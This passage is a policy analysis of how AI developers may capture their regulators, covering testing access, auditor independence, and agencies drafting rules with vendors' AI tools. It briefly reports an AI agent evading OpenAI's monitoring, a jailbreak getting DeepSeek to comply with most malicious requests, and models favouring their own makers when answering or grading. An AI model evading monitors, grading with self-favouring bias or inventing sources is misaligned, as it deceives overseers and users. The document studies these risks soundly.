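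OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles that Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Computer security has long worked this way, because publishing a security hole before it is fixed helps attackers. The case for waiting is weaker when a model flatters or deceives its users, since there may be no quick fix. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes roughly this distinction. Developers get advance warning of security holes that have a specific, feasible fix, while most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category.

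### Access by law

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel, or to judge whether the developer is complying with the AI Act when the documents it has obtained are not enough. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The developer may have to provide access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

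A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

This reverses several of the decisions described above. The Commission names the model, sets the deadline and picks the experts. It has to protect trade secrets, but the developer can't veto its conclusions. Even if the Office rarely uses these powers, having them should help it get more from informal requests, because a developer has less to gain from refusing if it expects a formal demand to follow.

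These powers have gaps. The Act applies to models on the European market and exempts research and testing before release, so lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents of summer 2026. A developer could also keep its best model out of Europe. Another government can interfere, as the American export order did with ENISA in June. The Office also has to know what to ask for, because a vague demand for "source code" could produce millions of lines that its 40 safety staff have no time to read.

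### Whether testers hold back

A tester who needs the developer's permission for the next test has a reason to be lenient in the current one. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, continued access is a favour the developer can trade for the tester's silence, and the developer loses almost nothing by threatening to withdraw it.

Even a tester who cares only about the public can have reason to soften a finding to keep access. Suppose that publishing a blunt finding would prevent 10 units of harm, and that continued access would let the same tester prevent 80 more over the next few years. If bluntness raises the chance of exclusion by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.2 × 80 = 16 units, so the tester would soften the finding. If a contract cut the added risk to 5 points, the expected loss would fall to 4 units, and the tester would publish the blunt finding. Exclusion would also matter less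 if an equally good tester took over, but a developer that has just expelled one critic is unlikely to look for another.

Good evidence on this comes from finance, where analysts need company managers to talk to them. *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) compared American analysts who had issued more and less favourable recommendations about a company's shares. Before October 2000, the more favourable analysts' forecasts improved more relative to their competitors' after they issued those recommendations, which suggests that managers rewarded them with information. That month a new rule stopped companies from giving material information to selected analysts, and the difference disappeared. Such rewards give analysts a motive to be favourable, though the study doesn't measure how many changed their recommendations because of it.

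The evidence on AI is thinner, and some of it is reassuring. Two METR reports do not read like the work of an organisation desperate to please the companies it assesses. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported in October that an AI agent could avoid the company's monitoring in several ways. A month later, Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI had kept METR on and preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors. In early November, three weeks after its staff moved into Anthropic's offices, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development. According to NPR, that report raised concern in the field.

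But both were public, and both companies were under intense scrutiny at the time. Expelling METR that autumn would have caused a scandal. We also can't see the findings that testers left out, or the testers whom developers never invited because they seemed likely to be difficult.

Regulators can avoid needing a developer's permission by testing models that anyone can download. In 2025 CAISI published a harsh evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of such models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI named the developer, whereas the British institute, in early results published in May 2024, identified the five models it had tested only by colours.

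These tests don't establish that testers are more willing to criticize developers when they don't need permission. DeepSeek's safeguards really were weak, the US government wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models, and the five models in the British tests were already public, so the institute needed no special access to them. A better comparison would follow one tester's reports on the same developer before and after the tester gained a legal right of access. The EU's new powers could eventually make that possible.

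### Auditors who depend on their clients

Many current government proposals for AI go beyond testing to auditing, in which an outside firm checks whether a company's safety controls work. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how this arrangement can affect audit results.

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator licenses the auditors, but the factories choose and pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

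1. they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
2. a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, higher than factories usually paid;
3. independent engineers returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. This made a clean report almost useless. Of every 100 factories, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit, because auditors caught at most 7 of the 59 violators. For a regulator who knew nothing else about a factory, a clean report lowered the chance of a violation from 59 per cent to 56 per cent at best.

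Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to file such a reading. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year also reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement did not come only from excluding dishonest audit firms. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

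This is unusually strong evidence, since the researchers assigned factories at random and checked the readings against independent ones. But we can't tell which of the changes produced the effect, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Assigning auditors at random might achieve little without the repeat measurements, or the other way round.

This remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Chimney emissions have a legal limit, whereas frontier models have few agreed limits. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading a few weeks later, but a model may have changed by the time a second team arrives. Hundreds of firms can measure soot, but very few can assess a frontier developer's controls, so auditors assigned at random would come from a small pool. Back-checks would also require tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point about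 METR's arrangement with Anthropic, saying that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and let the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. American law has long allowed this, because the agency has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, and these engineers dealt with it directly. From 2009 Boeing ran its own certification unit. The company selected the engineers, and they answered to its managers while acting on the FAA's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 45 people.

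The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The final report by the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee, published in September 2020, describes how information failed to reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn about it did not know of the change. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the respondents who represented the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

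The FAA delegated to Boeing's engineers because they knew the aircraft better than any official could. But that knowledge did not help the FAA when the engineers kept it to themselves, and the agency had too few staff of its own to notice what was missing.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it, allowed those engineers to speak to FAA staff directly, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate decisions about them. Congress kept delegation mainly because replacing it would be so expensive: the FAA's acting head had told the Senate in 2019 that it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2024, an expert panel found that members of Boeing's reorganised unit could still face retaliation. The FAA took back the final sign-off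 on each new MAX from Boeing in 2019 and began to return some of it in September 2025.

The rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to unapproved employees looks like a step backwards from those reforms. Congress had concluded that people inside the company need to be able to talk directly to the outside checker.

### The auditors of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It should also partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive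 all the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

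Trump's explanation was that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". In other words, he offered the government's lack of expertise as a reason to leave oversight to the companies. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more accurately as "police yourselves". Under the text published in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), companies have no role in policing each other. Each company arranges its own audit, and the auditor reports to that company's board.

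The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

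The order of these dates is odd because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check them against. The companies will also write those standards themselves. During that month, a good auditor could press for stricter standards, but a developer that wanted an easy audit could find out which auditing firms would accept lenient ones.

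Two states have gone beyond voluntary promises. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks under SB 813. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let developers choose whether to seek certification and from which approved organisation, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

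| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory, from licensed firms | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central fund | Not the factory |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless state rules prevent it |
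| SB 813, as first proposed | The developer, from a state-approved list | Presumably the developer | The developer can go elsewhere, and the state can withdraw approval |

The accord is weaker than the system that failed in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory and went to a regulator. The Illinois law does make audits compulsory, but a developer can still choose a firm that seems likely to be lenient and decline to renew the contract of one that wasn't.

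California can remove an auditor from its approved list, which gives auditors a reason not to be lenient. But Gujarat licensed its auditors too, and most of their reports of acceptable soot levels were still false. If developers choose among the approved organisations, those organisations will compete for their business, as credit rating agencies competed for business from the issuers whose bonds they rated. The threat of removal matters only if the state sometimes repeats an auditor's tests and finds the ones that were wrong. To do this, California will need its own testers and access to the models.

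## Using AI companies' tools to do regulatory work

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. ProPublica reported a month later that, according to one attendee, the presenter had said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the department wanted rules that were "good enough", and thought Gemini should take at most 20 minutes to draft one. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. Complex rules normally take months and sometimes years.

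The plan alarmed some staff at the department, whose rules cover the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines. In the demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule from a few keywords, but one employee recalled that it lacked the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer of the department, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to correct the drafts.

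By January the U.S. Department of Transportation had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published, according to an employee briefed on the matter. The department's AI policy (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used in a final action document. Under the policy, the department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, but staff must save anything that counts as an official record elsewhere. The published policy still has a placeholder, "JULY XX, 2026", for its effective date.

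Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, whose driverless taxis the department regulates. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule on how to assess the safety of driverless cars. In June 2026 the department proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. There is no evidence that Gemini drafted either rule, and the pedal proposal would help Tesla, whose Cybercab has no pedals, sooner than Waymo, whose current cars have them. But if the department carries out its plan to draft rules with Gemini, Google's tool will draft rules that govern its sister company.

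Using a developer's AI tools for regulatory work could give the developer influence in four ways. The model's suggestions could shape the rules, staff could lose the skill to check those suggestions, the developer could learn what the regulator is working on, and the developer could change or withdraw the tool. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### How far the tools have spread

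Reported uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced deals with several developers that cut the price to almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year. Google charged 47 cents, and Elon Musk's xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

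The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched its own assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. Its tasks include summarising reports of side effects and writing code for databases. The FDA's commissioner quoted a reviewer who said that a job of two to three days now took six minutes. This is one person's anecdote, and it leaves out the time spent checking the answer. Other officials gave Regulatory Focus (2025) mixed reviews, and one complained that the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, had no public information from after April 2024. In July, FDA staff told CNN that Elsa had invented studies.

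The FDA expanded Elsa anyway in 2026, releasing version 4.0 to all staff and merging more than 40 data sources into one platform. But in July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Like the Transportation Department, the FDA regulates some of its suppliers' products, such as the heart-rhythm software it has cleared for Google's Fitbit watches.

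Agencies also use AI to sort public comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a rule, opposing it or neutral, and the Transportation Department uses AI agents for similar work, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report. Counting supporters is of limited use because an agency has to answer significant points even if only one person, such as an engineer, raises them, and that one comment can matter more than thousands of copies of a petition.

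### What the model suggests and what it leaves out

People's writing tends to follow the suggestions they get. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

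Experts also follow bad suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 per cent to 20. Rule-writers have more time to think than radiologists, and colleagues who read their drafts, but a 30-day target would take away some of that advantage.

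The way an agency has its staff use a tool can add to the pressure to accept its recommendations. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then a cost-cutting team associated with Musk, introduced SweetREX, a program based mainly on Gemini. Skerry writes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that it was designed to do everything from choosing regulations to cut to drafting the final rules. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. According to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to justify themselves in writing, while those who agreed did not. This made it easier to agree, even for officials who didn't particularly trust the program.

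SweetREX searched for rules to remove because the administration wanted fewer rules, so we can learn little about Google's influence from its output. We would need evidence that models' outputs favour the companies that made them to show that influence.

The closest experiment is in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), by Lehr and colleagues. Across about 20,000 queries, four widely used models attached positive words to their own names, makers and chief executives more readily than to competitors'. They also favoured themselves or their makers in practical tasks, such as assessing proposals for security software. The preference vanished when the researchers used a programming interface, where the models often failed to recognise themselves. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor, it favoured the competitor. The bias therefore depended on what the model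 was told about its identity, and an office assistant that goes by its maker's brand name may well have that information.

A model can also reflect its owner's opinions. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects, and xAI then changed the model's instructions. A year later, panelists worried that government use of Grok could bring its owner's views into agencies' work (Newhouse, 2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). Musk also runs Tesla, another carmaker that the Transportation Department regulates.

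The idea that Gemini would draft a more lenient rule for Waymo is still conjecture, because a model that praises a company would not necessarily weaken a safety standard for it. A department could test this fairly cheaply by asking models from several companies to draft the same driverless-car rule many times, naming Waymo in half of the prompts and an invented company in the rest. Engineers could then rate the strictness of the drafts without knowing which company each prompt had named.

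Omissions are harder to detect than favouritism. An official can look up a study that a model cites and discover that it doesn't exist, but has nothing to look up when a summary leaves out an objection. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, similarly argues that a lawyer can easily check whether a model has read one case correctly, but would struggle to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. To test a tool that summarises comments, Ascher suggests running it on old rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis.

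Such a test should include comments written with AI. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) found that language models choosing between two descriptions of a product, film or scientific paper picked the AI-written one more often than people did. If the same is true of rulemaking, a sorting tool would give more weight to commenters who had used AI, even if it had no bias toward industry itself.

### Why agencies can't look inside

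Federal purchasing law makes these biases harder to investigate. Agencies usually buy AI under rules for commercial goods, which prevent them from demanding much more than an ordinary customer gets. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that an agency therefore can't compel a vendor to disclose how it trained the model, although the agency is expected under administrative law to explain how it reached its decision. It recommends a slower procedure in which agencies negotiate disclosure terms. Disclosure may help less than the blog suggests, though. Training data runs to trillions of words, and an official couldn't tell from a list of its sources whether the model is lenient towards Waymo. Officials would learn more by testing the model's drafts.

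AI-generated drafts can be tested only if agencies keep them. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* advises members of the public to ask agencies for the prompts they used and the resulting outputs. Under the Transportation Department's policy, this material will often be gone within a week unless someone judged it to be an official record. Deleting it also creates a risk for the department, since former officials told Bloomberg that courts may overturn rules if agencies can't explain AI's role in them. Companies that oppose strict rules could use that argument as easily as consumer groups that want stricter ones.

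### When one company's model grades another's

Bodies that test AI models face a similar problem. A safety test can produce many thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so testers often have a model grade them. Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI publishes, uses the model under test as the grader unless the tester chooses another.

AI models used as graders can favour models from their own developer. *Play Favorites* (2025), by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compared the scores that nine models gave to more than 5,000 answers with human experts' scores, to distinguish bias from accurate recognition of good answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored its own answers, and those of its developer's other models, higher than they deserved. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

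A grader's modest bias towards its own developer's model can be hard to detect. Suppose two models each give dangerous help on 100 of 1,000 malicious requests, and the grader catches 90 of these answers from a rival's model but only 80 from its own developer's. The published failure rates will be 9 per cent and 8 per cent, so the developer can advertise its model as safer. If people then recheck 200 random answers from each, they will find about 20 dangerous ones per model, of which the grader will have missed about two from the rival's and four from the developer's. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Testers would need to recheck many more answers, or use graders from several developers and look for disagreements.

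### Losing the skill to check

Most of the safeguards so far rely on staff who can recognise a bad draft, and staff may get worse at this if they stop writing drafts themselves. The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and the study compared these with examinations from the three months before AI was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

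Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients they examined without it (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Deskilling is only one explanation, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so a heavier workload may explain the decline. Examinations done with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original rate. If the AI helped at all, something other than reliance on it had probably changed too.

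A randomised experiment by two researchers working with Anthropic is easier to interpret, though it is about learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code, and a new rule-writer whose job is to proofread Gemini's drafts would be more like the latter.

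Neither study included regulators, whose work takes months and involves many people, so we don't know whether they would lose their skills, or how fast. Losing experienced staff is a more immediate problem. The mammography experiment suggests that they are the best at resisting a wrong suggestion, and the Transportation Department has been losing its lawyers while planning to rely on their corrections.

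Review time is also limited. Suppose each AI draft contains four serious errors. A careful review takes 100 hours and catches 95 per cent of them, while a quick one takes 25 hours and catches 60 per cent. With 1,000 hours, reviewers could check 10 rules carefully and leave 2 errors in total, or check 40 rules quickly and leave 64. For this reason, Ascher argues that an agency should limit its use of AI to what its staff can review. When Zerzan said "We're flooding the zone," he seemed to have the opposite in mind.

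These errors could help industry even if the model had no bias. Suppose half of the 64 hurt companies and half hurt the public. Companies have lawyers who read proposed rules closely, and might get 90 per cent of the errors that hurt them corrected. Public interest groups have less money, and might get 30 per cent of the errors that hurt the public corrected. About 3 errors that hurt companies would then survive, along with 22 that hurt the public. These proportions are invented, but Wagner described this imbalance in resources at the EPA.

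### What the vendor can see

An official who uses Gemini to draft a penalty against Waymo is typing it into a system run by Google, Waymo's sister company. The U.S. Department of Transportation states in the *Privacy Impact Assessment* for its Google software that Google's staff can't see the department's prompts or Gemini's outputs, and that Google doesn't train its models on them. The FDA made a similar promise about its AI tool, Elsa. According to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), Elsa runs in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive government data and does not learn from drug companies' confidential submissions.

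These promises seem credible, since a vendor caught reading a regulator's drafts would face lawsuits and probably lose its government customers. No such case appears to be public. The risk also predates AI. The Transportation Department's email, files, chat and video meetings run on Google's systems too, so the draft penalty would probably be on Google's servers even if nobody had opened Gemini. A chatbot adds a record of officials' questions, which would show a reader where they are unsure of the law or the facts. A company preparing for a court case would find this record more useful than a finished memo.

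Even without reading the regulator's material, the vendor might learn from bills and usage figures that an office has suddenly become busy, though probably not why. A company seems unlikely to gain much from this.

Testing bodies are more exposed, because a developer could in principle keep the questions they send to a model on its servers and use them to train its next model to pass. A contract can forbid this, but the testers would have trouble detecting a breach. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it avoided the problem by running them on servers it controlled, which was possible only because DeepSeek lets anyone download them.

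### Changing or withdrawing the tool

A vendor can change its model without the regulator's consent. In May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. An agency would notice a change that obvious, but it might miss an update that made the model slightly worse at summarising public comments, unless it reran a set of old cases after each change.

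The vendor can also raise the price, and nobody expects the 47-cent price to last. The Transportation Department has about 53,000 employees. Giving all of them a chatbot would cost $12.7 million a year at an illustrative price of $20 per person per month, which is more than the annual budget of the US government's testing centre for AI models. The discounts look like an ordinary attempt to win a large customer rather than a plan to influence regulators, and competition between the vendors should limit later increases. But an agency that has rebuilt its procedures around one product, or let staff go because of it, will have little bargaining power.

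A vendor could even threaten to withdraw its tool from an agency that was about to fine it. This is conjecture, and the threat would be reckless while competitors were eager to take over the contract. In the clearest case of withdrawal so far, the customer withdrew, not the vendor.

Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the ban while the case continued.

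Each side had leverage over the other. A company with a contract worth up to $200 million, small compared with its other revenue, could tell the world's most powerful military what it could not do with the company's software. The government responded by ending all its business with the company and putting the company's sales to defence contractors at risk. Other suppliers will have noticed that a refusal can be expensive. Developers are therefore less likely to try to bully a regulator that has the White House behind it, but the White House can also put pressure on the developers whose tools regulators use.

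The FDA had no part in the dispute, but it still had to move Elsa from Claude to Gemini. The switch was sudden and had little transparency, as Chew and Yang (2026) explained to drug companies in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* and its sequel, *Elsa's AI Model Migration*. Reviewers had spent nine months learning where Claude tended to go wrong. Gemini makes different mistakes, so much of that experience lost its value, and the agency needed to repeat any tests it had done on Claude. The ban also left agencies with fewer suppliers, which strengthened the position of those that remained, including Google.

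Regulators outside the United States have less influence over their access to these tools. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the US government sanctioned him, though Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. In June 2026 an American export order similarly cut off ENISA, which was trying to test a model. Agencies can protect themselves by keeping several suppliers or running models on their own machines, though both cost money. In March 2026 the GSA proposed contract terms that included provisions on control of data and the ability to move it to another supplier. Technology companies objected that the terms were vague and threatened their intellectual property.

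### Falling behind without AI

Refusing these tools would not make a regulator independent. Companies can now use AI to write long technical comments at almost no cost, and an agency that reads them unaided will be overwhelmed sooner than the agencies Wagner studied. With a good model, the EU AI Office's safety staff could at least search the source code they can demand from a developer. Without one, they would have to ask the developer where to look, which is the dependence they are trying to escape. Ascher, who is critical of the Transportation Department's plan, expects the next administration to want AI as well because it will have a lot of work and fewer staff.

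Some evidence suggests that the tools can do part of this work. The British government tested its comment sorter, Consult, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported in 2025 that the tool had found nearly the same themes as officials had. The government was evaluating its own product, but it did compare the tool's results with human work, as Ascher recommends.

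In the worked example from Crawford and Sobel's model, a regulator that deferred to the developer would gain only 0.010 from its own expertise, too little to justify a cost of 0.02. If AI reduced that cost to 0.005, even this regulator should acquire expertise. But if the AI tool has the same bias as the developer, its answer will be too lenient by the same 0.1, and the regulator will incur the 0.005 cost for a result it could have had by deferring.

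AI companies' tools are more suitable for regulatory work when officials can check an answer with less effort than it would take to produce it. For example, a model can compare a developer's latest safety report with the previous one and list the promises that have disappeared. An official can check the listed items in minutes by reading two passages for each, although the list may be incomplete. Drafting a safety rule is much less suitable, because the official has to work out what the rule should require before judging whether the draft requires it.

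## How rules come to favour established companies

Rules can favour established companies by requiring too little of them. They can also require things that these companies can easily supply but their rivals can't, which is close to the control of entry that Stigler described.

An agency that depends on established AI companies can act in good faith and still mistakenly write rules that favour them. If it can't tell whether a demanding test is feasible, it may drop the test when developers object. It may also copy the safety procedure that the largest developers already use if it can't design its own, so those developers would spend almost nothing to comply.

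### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm that wants to weaken its rivals is often better off making their business more expensive than selling below cost. Selling below cost loses money at once and pays off only if the rivals leave and stay away. Rivals with higher costs sell less straight away, so the firm can charge more even if none of them closes. Raising rivals' costs may also cost the firm very little. For example, a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals at no cost to a firm that already meets it.

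*United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, illustrates how a cost imposed on a whole industry can favour its large companies. A small coal company alleged that the large producers had agreed with the miners' union on an industry-wide wage that small mines couldn't afford. The large mines used more machinery and fewer miners, so high wages hurt them less.

Suppose buyers want 100 − p units of a product at price p. One large firm can make each unit for 20. Many small rivals accept the going price, and together they supply p − 20 units. The large firm serves the remaining demand, 120 − 2p, for a profit of

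(p − 20)(120 − 2p).

This is highest at a price of 40, where the large firm sells 40 units and earns 800. The rivals sell 20 units.

Now a safety rule adds 2 to the large firm's cost per unit and 12 to its rivals'. The rivals supply only p − 32, so the large firm faces demand of 132 − 2p and maximises its profit by charging 44. It sells 44 units and earns (44 − 22) × 44 = 968. Its profit has risen by 21 per cent, even after paying 88 to comply.

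In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, the large firm gains if the rule raises the price at which it could sell its old output by more than it raises its own cost per unit. In this example, the firm could sell its original 40 units at a price of 46 instead of 40, so it gains if the rule adds less than 6 to its cost per unit.

A developer's support for a rule that will cost it money is therefore weak evidence that it has the public in mind. But it isn't evidence of the opposite, because many good safety rules would have the same effect. In the example, buyers lose 232 in consumer surplus, the rivals lose 128 in profit, and the large firm gains 168, for a net loss of 192. If the rule prevents more than 192 of harm to everyone else, the public should want it, even though the large firm will profit.

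### Fixed costs and exemptions

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. A team to write safety reports and run tests might cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 20 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. If both would otherwise keep 15 per cent of their revenue as profit, the large company loses less than 1 per cent of its profit, while the small one goes from a profit of $7.5 million to a loss of $2.5 million.

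A fixed cost favours established companies by driving small companies out or stopping new ones from starting. Unlike the cost per unit in the earlier example, it doesn't make each additional sale more expensive, so companies that stay in the market have no direct reason to sell less.

Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue shifts the advantage to smaller ones. The $50 million company pays nothing, and the $10 billion one still pays $10 million. But a company that reaches the threshold takes on the full $10 million cost at once. If its margin is 15 per cent, it needs about $67 million in extra revenue to make up for that, so it might prefer to stay just below the threshold.

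California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, exempts smaller frontier developers from some of its requirements. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a frontier safety framework.

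The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The change helps companies with rich investors and few customers, which would have owed the full set of duties under the original version. The act takes effect in January 2027.

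Both laws are quite different from the $10 million example. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million. Start-ups that can't afford this are outside both laws, and for those that can, the cost of describing their models and reporting incidents is very small by comparison.

If these laws favour incumbents, it is more likely because they require too little. The largest developers had published safety frameworks before California required them, and each still writes its own. The EU's AI Act covers more companies. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. It doesn't exempt companies with low revenue, though it calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

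### What European privacy law did to small companies

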